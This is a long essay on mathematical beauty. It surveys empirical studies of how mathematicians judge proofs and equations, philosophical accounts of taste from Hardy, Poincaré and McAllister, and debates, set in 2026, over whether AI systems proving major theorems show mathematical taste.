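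We can repair the longer proof by noticing that the number of games in each round equals the drop in the number of players. The total is then (100 − 50) + (50 − 25) + (25 − 13) + (13 − 7) + (7 − 4) + (4 − 2) + (2 − 1), and everything cancels except 100 − 1. This version works for any number of players, but only because it now includes the argument about losers.

The idea connects with other proofs too. Throughout the tournament, the number of games played plus the number of players still in is 100, because each game raises the first number by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Cauchy's proof of Euler's formula also tracks a count that stays the same while the network shrinks. For a similar reason, splitting a chocolate bar of 40 squares into single squares takes 39 breaks in any order, since each break adds one piece. Still, Hardy would probably have put the tournament among the puzzles, because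 the argument about losers can be beautiful without the theorem being serious.

Philosophers of mathematics often argue from examples like this one. They show a proof, call it beautiful or explanatory, and rely on the reader to agree. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2014), Matthew Inglis, who researches mathematics education, and Andrew Aberdein, a philosopher, object that such arguments work only if mathematicians share the judgement, and that until recently nobody had checked whether they do. Between them, they have run several of the main experiments.

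### Which qualities go with beauty

In their first study, *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) borrowed a method from personality research. Psychologists have people rate how well many adjectives describe somebody they know, then look for adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together. Inglis and Aberdein applied this method to proofs. They recruited 255 mathematicians through American university departments, including 146 doctoral students and 86 faculty members. Each thought of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rated how accurately 80 adjectives described it, on a five-point scale.

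Inglis and Aberdein found that the adjectives formed four largely independent groups, which they labelled aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. This excludes a group of insults, such as "flimsy" and "careless", that hardly anyone used. "Beautiful" fell into the aesthetics group, while "simple" marked the low end of intricacy. The correlation between the two words was 0.08 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match), which was too small to distinguish from zero.

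Some of the other correlations give a rough test of Hardy's list. "Beautiful" correlated with "ingenious" (0.60), "striking" (0.59) and "deep" (0.53), which fits his criteria of unexpectedness and depth. Support for economy and generality is weak, because "beautiful" correlated only moderately with "efficient" (0.33) and hardly at all with "minimal" or "general" (both 0.12). The strongest correlation was with "elegant" (0.75). The correlation with "enlightening" was 0.57, which is relevant to philosophers who suspect that the beauty of a proof is really the understanding it gives.

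Inglis and Aberdein suggest that so many mathematicians have linked beauty with simplicity because memory misleads them. Simple proofs are easier to remember, so they come to mind first when somebody asks for a beautiful one. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. It is also doubtful that "simple" captures what Hardy meant by economy, which compares the tools with the result. Most people would call both tournament proofs simple, but only one of them proves a lot with very little.

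The ratings also can't show whether two mathematicians would agree, because each had a different proof in mind.

### Whether they agree

The first attempt to find out was informal. In 1988 David Wells, a British writer on mathematics and puzzles, invited readers of *The Mathematical Intelligencer* to score 24 theorems for beauty from 0 to 10. Wells (1991), in *Jsou to ty nejkrásnější?*, the Czech translation of his report, describes 76 completed forms, of which he set eight aside. One of those gave every theorem zero, on the grounds that mathematics is a tool and beauty belongs to art. The other 68 produced a ranking, from which these are some of the entries:

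| Place | Theorem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *e*^(*iπ*) = −1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | Euler's formula for polyhedra | 7.5 |
| 3 | There are infinitely many primes | 7.5 |
| 7 | The square root of 2 is irrational | 6.7 |
| 9 | Four colours are enough for any flat map | 6.2 |
| 10 | Every prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 is a sum of two squares in exactly one way | 6.0 |
| 20 | At any party, two people know the same number of those present | 4.7 |
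| 24 | A formula of Ramanujan's about ways of writing a number as a sum | 3.9 |

Both theorems that Hardy used as models scored well, but the theorem on sums of two squares, which he ranked among the finest in arithmetic, came tenth. Ramanujan's formula shared last place, although Hardy's collaborator J. E. Littlewood had singled it out as supremely beautiful and one reader gave it 12 out of 10.

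Readers disagreed about whether the same feature made a theorem more or less beautiful. David Singmaster marked the two-squares theorem down because it has no simple proof, while Wells thought this a sign of depth and would have marked it up. Some readers marked theorems down for being too easy, yet more than a quarter gave the one about parties at least 7. Alan Laverty considered giving 10 to a theorem about an icosahedron inside an octahedron but gave it 2. Wells concluded that it is at best a gross oversimplification to think that mathematicians mostly agree about beauty.

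Wells's readers chose to take part, though, and they were judging theorems, mostly without proofs. Tony Gardiner complained that theorems usually aren't beautiful and that the ideas and proofs are what attract people. Wells also suspected that reputation had helped the famous results at the top.

For a sharper test, Inglis and Aberdein showed 112 mathematicians a single proof from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection by Martin Aigner and Günter Ziegler. The title refers to the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős's idea of an imaginary book in which God keeps the perfect proof of every theorem. The proof they chose shows that if finitely many points in the plane don't all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them.

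L. M. Kelly's proof starts with all the lines that pass through at least two of the points. Among these lines and the points not on them, let *P* and a line be the pair with the smallest distance between them. Suppose this line contained three or more of the points. Then at least two of them would be on the same side of the foot of the perpendicular from *P* to the line (one may be at the foot itself). Consider a new line from *P* through whichever of those two is farther from the foot. The other one is closer to the new line than *P* was to the old one, which contradicts the choice of the closest pair. So the chosen line contains exactly two points.

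Aigner and Ziegler called this proof "simply the best", but 60.4% of the 112 mathematicians rated it below the midpoint on an aesthetic scale from 4 to 20, and 31.5% rated it above. They fell into three groups: 51 rated it high for aesthetics, precision and utility, 25 found it useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and 36 gave it low marks for everything. Neither research area nor seniority predicted how they judged it.

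The result looks somewhat worse for beauty than it is because the scale consisted of four adjectives, "ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking", that had gone together with "beautiful" in the earlier study. A mathematician could find Kelly's argument lovely without thinking it profound. But this can't easily explain the wide spread in people's ratings.

Reputation does seem to play a part, as Wells suspected. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, repeated the experiment with 203 mathematicians and told half of them where the proof came from. Sa and colleagues report that pure mathematicians who knew the source rated the proof more highly than those who didn't, while applied mathematicians rated it much the same either way. Erdős worked mostly in pure mathematics, so his imaginary book probably means more to pure mathematicians.

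Sa and colleagues, including Inglis, suspected that rating scales were creating some of the disagreement, because two people can rank equations in the same order even if one gives lower scores. So instead of asking for scores, they showed people two equations at a time and asked which was more beautiful. Each person compared 20 pairs drawn from a set of 20 equations. The participants were 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British undergraduates in mathematics.

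From these choices the researchers calculated a score for each equation. To check whether the scores were consistent within each population, they repeatedly drew two random groups of 12 judges from it and correlated the two groups' scores. The average correlation was 0.72 for both the British and the Chinese mathematicians and 0.70 for the undergraduates. Across populations, the British and Chinese mathematicians' scores correlated at 0.85, and those of the British mathematicians and undergraduates at 0.78. All three populations ranked *e*^(*iπ*) + 1 = 0 first, and both populations of mathematicians ranked the second Bianchi identity, an equation about curvature, last.

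They then gave 31 British mathematicians pairs drawn from eight proofs. Agreement was slightly lower, at 0.64. Euclid's proof about primes ranked first, and an algebraic proof of an inequality about polynomials ranked last. Under the standard form of their statistical model, the scores imply that a mathematician would choose Euclid's proof over the last one about 88% of the time, and over the runner-up about two-thirds of the time.

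Simplicity was more clearly linked to beauty here than in the adjective study. Among British mathematicians, equations scored 0.89 points lower for every ten extra characters, and scores ran from −1.46 to 2.39. The effect was smaller among undergraduates. Among Chinese mathematicians, longer equations also scored lower, but the difference could have been due to chance. Sa and colleagues admit that length is a crude measure of an equation's simplicity, and it may have little to do with what makes a proof simple.

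Sa and colleagues also summarise a 2021 experiment by Gregor Hayn-Leichsenring and two colleagues, which is broadly in line with theirs. Twenty mathematics undergraduates and twenty other students sorted 64 equations into nine piles, from extremely unaesthetic to extremely aesthetic. The number of equations in each pile was fixed, so the students again had to compare equations with one another. The mathematics students agreed with one another more than the other students did, and they preferred equations with fewer symbols. Both groups preferred equations they already knew.

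The main weakness of the evidence for agreement is that people may have favored mathematics they already knew. Sa and colleagues didn't measure how well their participants knew each equation, and *e*^(*iπ*) + 1 = 0 has been famous for its beauty for generations. Euclid's proof may also have won because people love the theorem, which came third in Wells's poll without a proof. Asking mathematicians to choose between two proofs of the same unfamiliar theorem would better test whether they share a sense of what makes a proof beautiful.

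In Sa's doctoral thesis, mathematicians and undergraduates generally agreed about which objects were beautiful, but they seemed to disagree about what mathematical beauty consists of. People can evidently find the same object beautiful for different reasons, which may be why nobody has improved much on Hardy's disjointed remarks.

### The feeling of beauty, and people without training

Other researchers have asked whether beauty in mathematics resembles beauty elsewhere. In 2014 the neuroscientist Semir Zeki and his colleagues, one of them the mathematician Michael Atiyah, gave 60 equations to 15 postgraduate and postdoctoral mathematicians. According to The Aperiodical (2014), a mathematics blog, the participants rated each equation from −5 (ugly) to +5 (beautiful). About two weeks later they rated them again as ugly, neutral or beautiful while lying in a brain scanner. Equations they called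 beautiful produced a stronger response in a brain region that is also active when people enjoy beauty in other things. Differences in how well they understood the equations didn't account for this.

The scans support Rieger's claim that mathematicians mean the word "beautiful" literally, at least in that they have a similar feeling. They don't show that different mathematicians have that feeling about the same equations. Even the same person's ratings were not entirely consistent before and during the scan. Sa and colleagues note that the two sets correlated at 0.61, with some large shifts, and wonder whether we should expect mathematicians to agree with one another if they don't always agree with themselves. Part of the mismatch probably comes from reducing eleven grades to three.

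Zeki's team also tested 12 people who had studied mathematics only until the age of 16. They said they understood almost none of the equations, but some found a few beautiful, presumably because of how the equations looked on the page.

In 2019 the psychologist Samuel Johnson and the mathematician Stefan Steinerberger studied how people without mathematical training judge proofs. They used four proofs and nine criteria, such as elegance, intricacy and universality, according to Neuroscience News' *We like our math like we like our art*. The 300 participants agreed more often than chance would predict about the ways in which the proofs were beautiful, according to Therapy Toronto's *Study looks at how people gauge the beauty of math*. They also tended to agree on which paintings and pieces of classical music matched each proof. Johnson was surprised that ratings of qualities such as clarity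 could predict which painting other participants had paired with a proof. Inglis told Scientific American that the results were "quite counterintuitive, albeit very persuasive", because his own work had led him to expect unstable judgements.

A result can be better than chance and still be weak, however, and an argument that an untrained person can follow in a few minutes is much simpler than research mathematics. Hardy thought that fully appreciating harder proofs takes considerable technical skill, and none of these experiments contradicts that.

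### What disagreement would mean

If the less favourable results are right and mathematicians differ widely about which proofs are beautiful, a referee who rejects a proof as ugly is reporting a preference that the next referee may not share. Hardy's first test, beauty, would give different results depending on who applied it, and a journal that used it would be choosing papers by its editors' tastes. The disagreement matters less when mathematicians choose what to work on, because they can rely on their own taste.

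Even if mathematicians can't agree on whether a proof is beautiful, mathematics could still be an art, because people disagree about paintings and poems too. In that respect the proof would be more like a poem than a bridge, even though they can check that it is correct.

Research on the visual arts has had the same problem with method. Sa and colleagues mention studies from the 1950s in which people from different cultures disagreed about designs and works of art, and later studies in which they largely agreed. Some of these studies had people rank a whole set, while others had them judge works singly or in pairs. Researchers running the mathematical experiments may have unintentionally repeated this history.

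Agreement among mathematicians wouldn't prove that beauty is a property of the proof itself. Mathematicians in Britain and China learn much of the same material and many of the same famous examples, so they may also have learned the same preferences. Sa and colleagues argue that the two mathematical cultures remain distinct, but they claim only that their results give no reason to reject the view that beauty is objective.

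### Standards that follow success

The philosopher James McAllister proposes that such preferences come from what he calls the aesthetic induction, which he set out for the sciences in *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996). In his account, scientists notice, not always deliberately, what their successful theories have in common, and come to find those features attractive. In Inglis and Aberdein's summary, theories that fit the evidence come to look beautiful in time. On this view, scientists' sense of beauty reflects what has worked before and changes more slowly than the science does.

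Some history in Wells's report fits this theory. Geometers once regarded projection, which transfers a figure from one plane to another as a lamp casts a shadow, as a kind of swindle that violated elegance and purity. The group theorist William Burnside thought that stating one of his problems in purely abstract form would repel many people. Projection and abstract statements have since become ordinary. Results may also seem less beautiful as they become familiar. The French writer François Le Lionnais thought that *e*^(*iπ*) = −1 had become so natural that it was almost insipid, although Wells's readers still ranked it first.

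McAllister's theory needs some adjustment to apply to proofs. A scientific theory can fit the evidence well or badly, whereas every correct proof establishes its theorem completely. Success for a proof would have to mean something else, perhaps settling a question people cared about or supplying a method that leads to further theorems.

The theory's predictions about machine proofs depend on this choice. Mathematicians have long disliked computer-assisted proofs, and the philosopher Ulianov Montaño tried to explain why in a 2012 article. If success means settling famous questions, proofs like the 17 million lines of Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis are among the most successful ever written. Mathematicians should gradually come to like the features such proofs share, even great length and long lists of cases, and younger mathematicians should do so sooner. If success means supplying methods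 that people go on to use, only the machine proofs that somebody manages to read and learn from will affect taste.

There may be a limit to how far taste can move in either case. In 2005 McAllister himself wrote that mathematicians have traditionally found proofs beautiful when they are brief and simple, and that it matters most whether a reader can grasp the proof "in a single act of mental apprehension". How much a person can grasp at once depends on human memory and attention, which won't expand just because long proofs have succeeded. Nobody can get used to 17 million lines the way geometers got used to projection, which was only unfamiliar. People may instead find short proofs inside the long ones and admire those.

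A rival explanation is that people come to like what they see often, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. It accounts for much of the same evidence, including the popularity of famous equations. Machine proofs could help separate the two theories, since a method may settle many conjectures even though hardly anyone reads the proofs. McAllister's theory allows the method's features to become more appealing in that case, but mere exposure doesn't. To test this, researchers could show mathematicians the same pairs of short and long proofs every few years and see whether their preferences change.

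## Taste, and whether a machine can have it

The mathematicians who rated Kelly's proof were judging a complete, correct argument, but mathematicians rely on taste earlier, before anyone knows how the work will turn out. They use it to decide which question is worth a year's work, which approach to try first and which definitions to build on. Someone can make one of these choices well and another badly. In 1946 Paul Erdős picked an excellent question when he asked how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane, but the answer he conjectured was wrong, and nearly everyone believed it for eighty years.

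### Poincaré's sieve

The best-known account of how taste works comes from Henri Poincaré's *L'Invention Mathématique* (1908). He had spent fifteen days trying to prove that a certain class of functions, which he later called Fuchsian, could not exist. One evening he drank black coffee, couldn't sleep, and felt ideas colliding until pairs locked together. By morning he had shown that such functions do exist. Later, as he stepped onto an omnibus during a geological excursion, he realized that the transformations he had used were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He hadn't been thinking about the problem, but he felt certain at once and checked the result when he got home.

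In Poincaré's explanation, conscious work picks out ideas that are likely to matter and sets them moving, even when it seems to fail. The unconscious mind then combines them in far more ways than anyone could try deliberately. Nearly all the combinations are useless and never reach awareness. Only those that appeal to the mathematician's sense of beauty, which Poincaré compared to a delicate sieve, become conscious. The mathematician then has to work consciously again to check the idea and write it out, because the unconscious never produces a long calculation in finished form.

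Poincaré thought beauty was a good guide to usefulness because the parts of a beautiful combination fit together so well that the mind can take in the whole without losing the details, and such an arrangement often suggests a general law. His most interesting evidence was that when one of his sudden ideas turned out to be false, he almost always noticed that it would have been elegant if true. This is what we should expect if the mind unconsciously selects ideas for elegance and checks their truth later. Still, the evidence is one man's memory, decades afterwards, of a process he couldn't observe.

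Poincaré preferred to think that the unconscious mind produces combinations automatically and that the sense of beauty chooses among them. The Marginalian (2013), a website about culture, gives as his conclusion a passage in which the unconscious self has tact and "knows how to choose", but in his essay this is only a hypothesis, and one he says he would hate to accept. The view he preferred is easier to apply to machines, since computers are good at producing combinations automatically, though choosing among them is the hard part.

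### The argument against machines

Poincaré concluded that anybody without this sense of beauty would never be a real creator in mathematics. People who doubt that AI can do real mathematics often rely on an argument like this one:

1. Good mathematics needs taste, because there are far too many possible theorems and arguments to search through.
2. Taste comes from human experience.
3. Machines don't have human experience, so they will lack taste and won't do good mathematics.

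The probabilist Márton Balázs (2026), in *The Power of Beauty and Elegance*, defends something like the first premise. He sees people competing with machines that have enormous knowledge and computing power. People's advantage is an intuition for beauty and elegance, which guides them through the vast number of potential theorems. He writes that, in his "limited understanding", language models are still very far from a useful sense of beauty. If he is wrong, he expects mathematics to shrink into an exotic art with little funding. He submitted the essay on 24 September, before OpenAI released its hundreds of results.

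Klainerman supports the second premise. He argues that hunger, pain, fear and desire shape human thought, and he doubts that cameras and mechanical limbs could give a machine the same experience. He lists taste and aesthetic sense among the attributes that determine which questions people pursue. He doesn't deny that AI can prove hard theorems, but he disagrees with Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist who won a Fields Medal in 2026. Tsimerman predicted that July that AI would also propose new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years, and Klainerman called the prediction irresponsible.

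The argument's third step follows only if human experience is the only possible source of taste. Even if people get their taste from experience, machines might get theirs from somewhere else.

### Can search replace taste?

Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with ten plausible moves at each. That makes 10²⁰ routes. A mathematician whose judgement leaves two moves worth trying at each step has only about a million. A machine that works a billion times faster but has no judgement would still take about 100,000 times as long. If the proof takes only eight steps, the machine has 100 million routes to try and the mathematician has 256, so the machine finishes first. Speed can therefore replace taste when a proof is short or when there are few plausible moves, but not in a deep search.

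A machine can also do without taste when there is a number to improve. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) describes FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes programs that construct mathematical objects and an automatic evaluator scores the results. FunSearch found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than any previously known. A cap set is a collection of points, in a grid with three positions in each direction, that contains no three points in a line. Since a bigger cap set is better, the system doesn't need a way to judge whether one is interesting.

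So far, people have mostly chosen the questions. After OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, nine mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof with their comments, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom et al., 2026). One of them, Daniel Litt, wrote that people choose a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from going through entire lists of problems and solving some of them. OpenAI's October release, which contained 372 results by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson's count in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), also followed this AI pattern. The model needed little taste to pick its targets, because mathematicians had spent decades deciding which problems belonged on the lists.

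### Where a machine's taste could come from

Klainerman points out that language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that led to them. But some machines have learned to choose well without any record of human thinking. Many school geometry competition problems require the solver to draw an extra point or line that the question doesn't mention, and finding the right one takes flair. AlphaGeometry, as Moradifam describes it, combines a language model that proposes such constructions with a program that works out their consequences. Its developers trained the language model on a large set of synthetic examples instead of human solutions. The system, which has no body, solved 25 of 30 olympiad-level problems.

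This works because an added line either leads to a proof or doesn't, so the developers can tell which choices to reward. Nobody has an equally clear signal for choosing questions or definitions. Klainerman asks what the loss function (the score that training tries to improve) would be for discovering algebra, calculus or genetics. Nobody can write down such a score for people either, yet mathematicians still acquire taste. If McAllister is right that taste follows past success, the literature already contains much of what a machine would need, since it shows which definitions and conjectures led to more mathematics and which didn't, though it leaves out the dead ends that people never published.

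Researchers who work on AI tend to expect the gap to close. *Math after AI*, an essay on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, says that people who think AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories are "bound to be disappointed". It gives no evidence for this forecast, so experts' findings about the proofs themselves are a better test.

### The unit distance proof

Erdős's own construction is a square grid. The squared distance between two grid points is a sum of two squares, and some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways, such as 65, which is 1² + 8² and also 4² + 7². A point well inside a large grid therefore has 16 others at distance √65, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes that distance 1. Larger grids allow numbers with more such sums, so the number of neighbours per point grows, but more slowly than any fixed power of the number of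 points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

OpenAI's model replaced the whole numbers with number fields, which are number systems made by adding solutions of equations to the fractions. Adding √2, for example, gives the numbers *a* + *b*√2, where *a* and *b* are fractions. Each of these numbers takes two fractions to describe, so the field has degree 2. The model used a sequence of fields of increasing degree, each of which gives a set of points in the plane. As the degree *d* rises, both the number of points and the average number of neighbours at distance 1 grow exponentially. If there were 100^*d* points with 2^*d* neighbours each, the number of neighbours would always be the number of points to the power of about 0.15. Any fixed positive power disproves the conjecture. The actual power is much smaller, about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the version by Alon and colleagues.

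They disagreed somewhat about how new the construction was. The fields come from a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich, and people had already used them to build codes and pack spheres. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, called the construction a natural though highly non-trivial generalisation of the original grid. He thought specialists might be disappointed that it brought no powerful new geometric tools. Arul Shankar thought it showed that AI models can have original, ingenious ideas and carry them out.

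Gowers proposed measuring this by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, with surprising hints counting for more. For this proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and the second, in effect, to generalise the standard one. Will Sawin supplied another: let the degree of the fields grow while keeping certain primes bounded. Gowers guessed that the whole list would be fairly short. He thought that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a bound in a related Erdős problem, on the number of different distances among points in the plane, would have needed a much longer list.

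None of the nine called the proof ugly. Noga Alon found the use of number theory "elegant and clever", Shankar praised "a very beautiful idea" and thought the proof very human, and Melanie Matchett Wood called the argument beautiful. Litt found it natural as well as clever. But they knew the proof came from a model, and people had already improved the text with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The mathematics could also be simpler. It controlled many primes at once, and after reading it Sawin saw that a single prime was enough.

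The episode counts against the first premise, because human experts' taste had led them away from the answer. Sawin explained that this happened because replacing Erdős's grid with points from any one fixed field gives the same estimate, so there is no sign that changing the field will help. Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but called it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Wood believed that the same experts, with similar time, would have found the counterexample, but nobody had a reason to assemble them.

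It is harder to say whether the model itself showed taste. Shankar read the model's recorded reasoning and found that it spent most of its effort on counterexamples. It ran quickly through ideas from many areas, then became methodical when it reached the one that worked. He credited some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a bias towards constructions. We can't tell from a single success whether the model had good judgement or a bias that happened to suit the problem. Wood also pointed out that the result doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof.

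### The Unique Games proof

By August, people who followed the field agreed fairly well on what AI proofs were like. In May, Davide Castelvecchi (2026) reported in the *Nature* feature *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that the systems were still mostly rehashing techniques from the literature. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) sorted the results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques.

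The October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture fits neither description. Proofs in this area usually record the answer to a puzzle in a highly redundant table, called a code, and check it by reading very few entries. The standard long code lists the value that every possible yes-or-no function takes at the answer. A noise test reads the entries for two functions that differ only slightly and checks that they agree.

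The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, read OpenAI's paper on the night of its release and texted her husband, Aaronson, who published the messages. She found "a completely new bizarre code" with its own noise test, built by a strange recursive construction. She called it "some alien craziness", different from both the long code and a later, shorter one. Aaronson wrote that another result in the same release, a faster method for multiplying matrices, also took a completely different approach from the methods behind earlier records.

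Moshkovitz was scathing about the writing. The paper cites earlier work without explaining how its methods get around known impossibility results, and she thought it was impossible to read without AI help. To find out what the noise test guarantees, she had to ask OpenAI's model Astra, which pieced the claims together from all over the paper. Unlike the unit distance paper, this one had a new idea but was badly written. She didn't call the idea ugly, but she suspected that a proof might exist using a different code, the half-space code, which she considered natural. By the standards of Raman-Sundström and Öhman, she was complaining about transparency and fit.

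These were first impressions from one evening. Hardy's criteria allow for a proof that is astonishing at first and later seems inevitable, and Moshkovitz herself thought there was a lot to learn "from the aliens". The October proof shows that a machine can produce a central idea that a leading specialist doesn't recognise from the literature.

### Gowers on the missing "nose"

In May, Gowers reported in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) that the model had produced a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour without serious mathematical input from him. In August, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), he tried to work out what such models still lacked. He observed that nearly all their most famous results were examples or counterexamples, but he doubted that models have any special affinity for statements of that form, since almost every proof involves searching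 for something, such as a stronger claim that makes an induction work.

His explanation was that models know a great deal of mathematics and can keep trying after many failures. This suits problems best solved by trying many ideas, not necessarily new ones, until one works. It also suits finding examples by testing a stock of standard ones, which requires little judgement. It is less suited to guessing an example, working out why it fails, and making a better guess, because this works only if the mathematician can tell whether each guess is getting closer. Gowers calls this ability a "nose". It lets people rule out most possibilities without exploring them, and he expected any lasting human advantage to be in problems too deep and too branching to search without it.

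His evidence that models lacked it came from using them. ChatGPT 5.6 Pro often proposed approaches that looked promising until he thought about them carefully. It also kept reporting that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded encouraging at first, but after five such reports there was no obvious progress. He thought more training might not fix this, because published proofs leave out the false starts and a machine that searches so fast gains little from pruning. Developers could change that by penalising dead ends during training. He thought models would probably acquire a nose, perhaps within a year or two.

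Some of this soon became outdated, as he had predicted. OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture less than two months after his post, and Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, so counterexamples no longer make up nearly all of the famous results. But we can't tell from a theorem's difficulty how the machine found its proof. OpenAI's success on the Navier–Stokes problem with thousands of agents could have come from good judgement, an enormous search or both.

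Gowers said he would be convinced by a proof whose method is new, surprising and hard to find by accident, but later comes to seem beautiful and natural. His model was the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how large cap sets can be as the number of dimensions grows. The proof used a method unlike anything he had considered, and a flurry of further results followed. The Unique Games code seems to meet the criterion of surprise. Whether it comes to seem natural depends on how people see it once they understand it.

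### Do models find the same things interesting?

Researchers can also test taste directly by asking people and models to judge the same problems. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compares models' judgments with those of two groups: crowdsourced participants who had studied college mathematics, and International Mathematical Olympiad competitors. Many models broadly agreed with people about which problems were interesting, but most failed to reproduce the distribution of human ratings. The models also agreed only weakly with people about why a problem was interesting.

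A model can match the judges' average rating of a problem without capturing how much their ratings vary. If half the judges love a problem and half find it dull, a model that always gives it a middling score matches the average without agreeing with any of them. This would matter in research, where mathematicians with different tastes explore different directions, while a thousand copies of one model might all choose the same one. The mismatch in reasons matters too, because someone who likes a problem for the wrong reason will probably misjudge the next one.

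The researchers also had models invent problems and found that, after invalid ones were filtered out, the models could produce engaging problems. None of this work involved research mathematicians or open questions, however, and the experiment came before the models of 2026. The results are evidence that models have absorbed much of what people find interesting in a puzzle, but they don't show whether models could choose a research programme.

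In the clearest cases of machines contributing to new conjectures, people have shared the work. Moradifam describes a study of knots by Davies and colleagues, in which machine learning revealed an unexpected relationship between two ways of describing a knot, one algebraic and one geometric. Mathematicians then recognised what the pattern might mean, stated it precisely as a theorem, and proved it.

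### Tastes that change

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026), the philosopher James Owen Weatherall and the mathematician Jesse Wolfson argue that mathematicians' interests have changed over the past fifty or a hundred years, and that in a healthy field they will change again. They conclude that a system which predicts the judgements of some fixed group doesn't reproduce the process by which interests evolve. Burnside feared that group theory would repel people. A system that had perfectly learned his contemporaries' taste would have marked down its abstract style, which later became ordinary.

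The objection works against a model that is trained once, but it is weaker against one that keeps learning from new results and from the reactions to them. Weatherall and Wolfson consider this second case, in which AI results might lead mathematicians to find new topics interesting, which would lead to new AI results, and so on. They still think something would be missing, because the machine would conjecture and prove its theorems for the wrong reasons. They value the process by which people move from understanding one structure to asking about the next, in conversation with other mathematicians.

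A machine could choose the same questions as the best mathematicians and still not satisfy this second objection, which is no longer about ability. Moradifam similarly writes that AI doesn't by itself determine what mathematicians should regard as interesting or deep. That is partly a claim about who has the authority to decide, and better models wouldn't refute it. Weatherall and Wolfson do allow that a machine's work becomes valuable once it stimulates new ideas in the people who read it. In their view, even a machine with excellent taste contributes to mathematics only when people take up the questions it has chosen.

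## Mathematics valued for its uses

Weatherall and Wolfson care why somebody proves a theorem, but an engineer who needs the result doesn't have to. On the instrumental view, mathematics is valuable for its uses, so a theorem is worth the same whether a machine or a mathematician proves it. This is a view about the purpose of mathematics, whereas the engineering view is about how people make proofs, so someone can hold one without the other.

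People who value mathematics for its uses want different things from it. Governments want better technology, some mathematicians want true theorems regardless of who finds them, and AI companies want problems to test their models on.

### A source of technology

DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), a call for proposals from the US military's research agency, describes mathematics as "the source of the most transformative technological advances". The agency wants an AI collaborator that would speed up mathematics by orders of magnitude. It lists hard problems that the country may not have decades to solve, including better climate models, quantum computing, cybersecurity and faster ways to factor numbers. Under this programme, UCLA (2026) signed a $5 million contract for a team that includes Terence Tao.

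In its call for proposals, DARPA writes that progress comes from "improved understanding, not mere technical correctness", and it asks for lemmas that people can use in other problems as well as for theorems. The proposed test is narrower. An evaluator removes a lemma from a paper or textbook, and the system has to supply it, prove it formally and explain it in ordinary language. DARPA wants the system to succeed on 90% of the problems, a hundred times faster than a graduate student working by hand. A system that passes has learned which lemmas mathematicians found useful, but it may still be unable to invent an abstraction nobody has thought of.

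In *The Mathematician* (1947), John von Neumann, who had worked on set theory, quantum mechanics and early computers, gave a different reason for staying close to the sciences. He thought they had given mathematics its best ideas. Geometry began as an empirical subject. Kepler made early attempts at integration to measure the volume of kegs, and Newton developed calculus together with mechanics. Calculus had no rigorous foundation for about 150 years afterwards, yet von Neumann thought the mathematics of that period was as good as any.

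He also thought that mathematicians, like artists, choose problems and judge results mainly by aesthetic standards, and he saw a danger in this. A subject that moves far from its empirical source can become art for art's sake, and may end up as "a disorganized mass of details and complexities". Von Neumann allowed that people with exceptionally good taste could prevent this, as could close contact with more empirical subjects. Otherwise, the only remedy he knew was to bring in new ideas from experience. He named no subject that had degenerated, because he thought the examples too technical for his audience, so readers have to take the warning largely on trust. If he was right, the same could happen to the work of a machine that found all its problems in the existing literature, and it could go on producing correct but insignificant theorems indefinitely.

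### Truths worth having, whoever finds them

In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists objected to AI companies' race to solve open problems. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agreed with them that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but called understanding "in some sense, a luxury".

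Nguyen pointed out that the natural world is full of things we don't fully understand, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, is thousands of pages long, more than any one person can fully absorb. He thought that Platonists, who believe that mathematical truths exist whether or not anyone understands them, should welcome a machine that finds more of them. He compared proving theorems with finding longitude at sea, which once took enormous effort. Nobody regrets that a GPS receiver now gives anyone an exact position.

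Hardy was a Platonist too. He believed that mathematical reality lies outside us and that theorems are only notes of what we observe there. But his example about 8712 and 9801 shows that he didn't think truth was enough to make a theorem worth having. Nguyen doesn't quite think so either, because the truths he wants Platonists to welcome are those "that we find useful". His comparison with GPS works only if the user of a theorem is like a sailor, who needs the position and doesn't care how the receiver found it.

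### A test for machines

When OpenAI (2026) announced the unit distance result in May, it called mathematics "a particularly clear testbed for reasoning". The problems are precise, people can check the proofs, and a long argument fails if any part of it fails. OpenAI expected the same abilities to be useful in biology, engineering and medicine, and described them as a step towards automating research, including research on AI. It gave no measurements of how well skill at proofs carries over to medicine.

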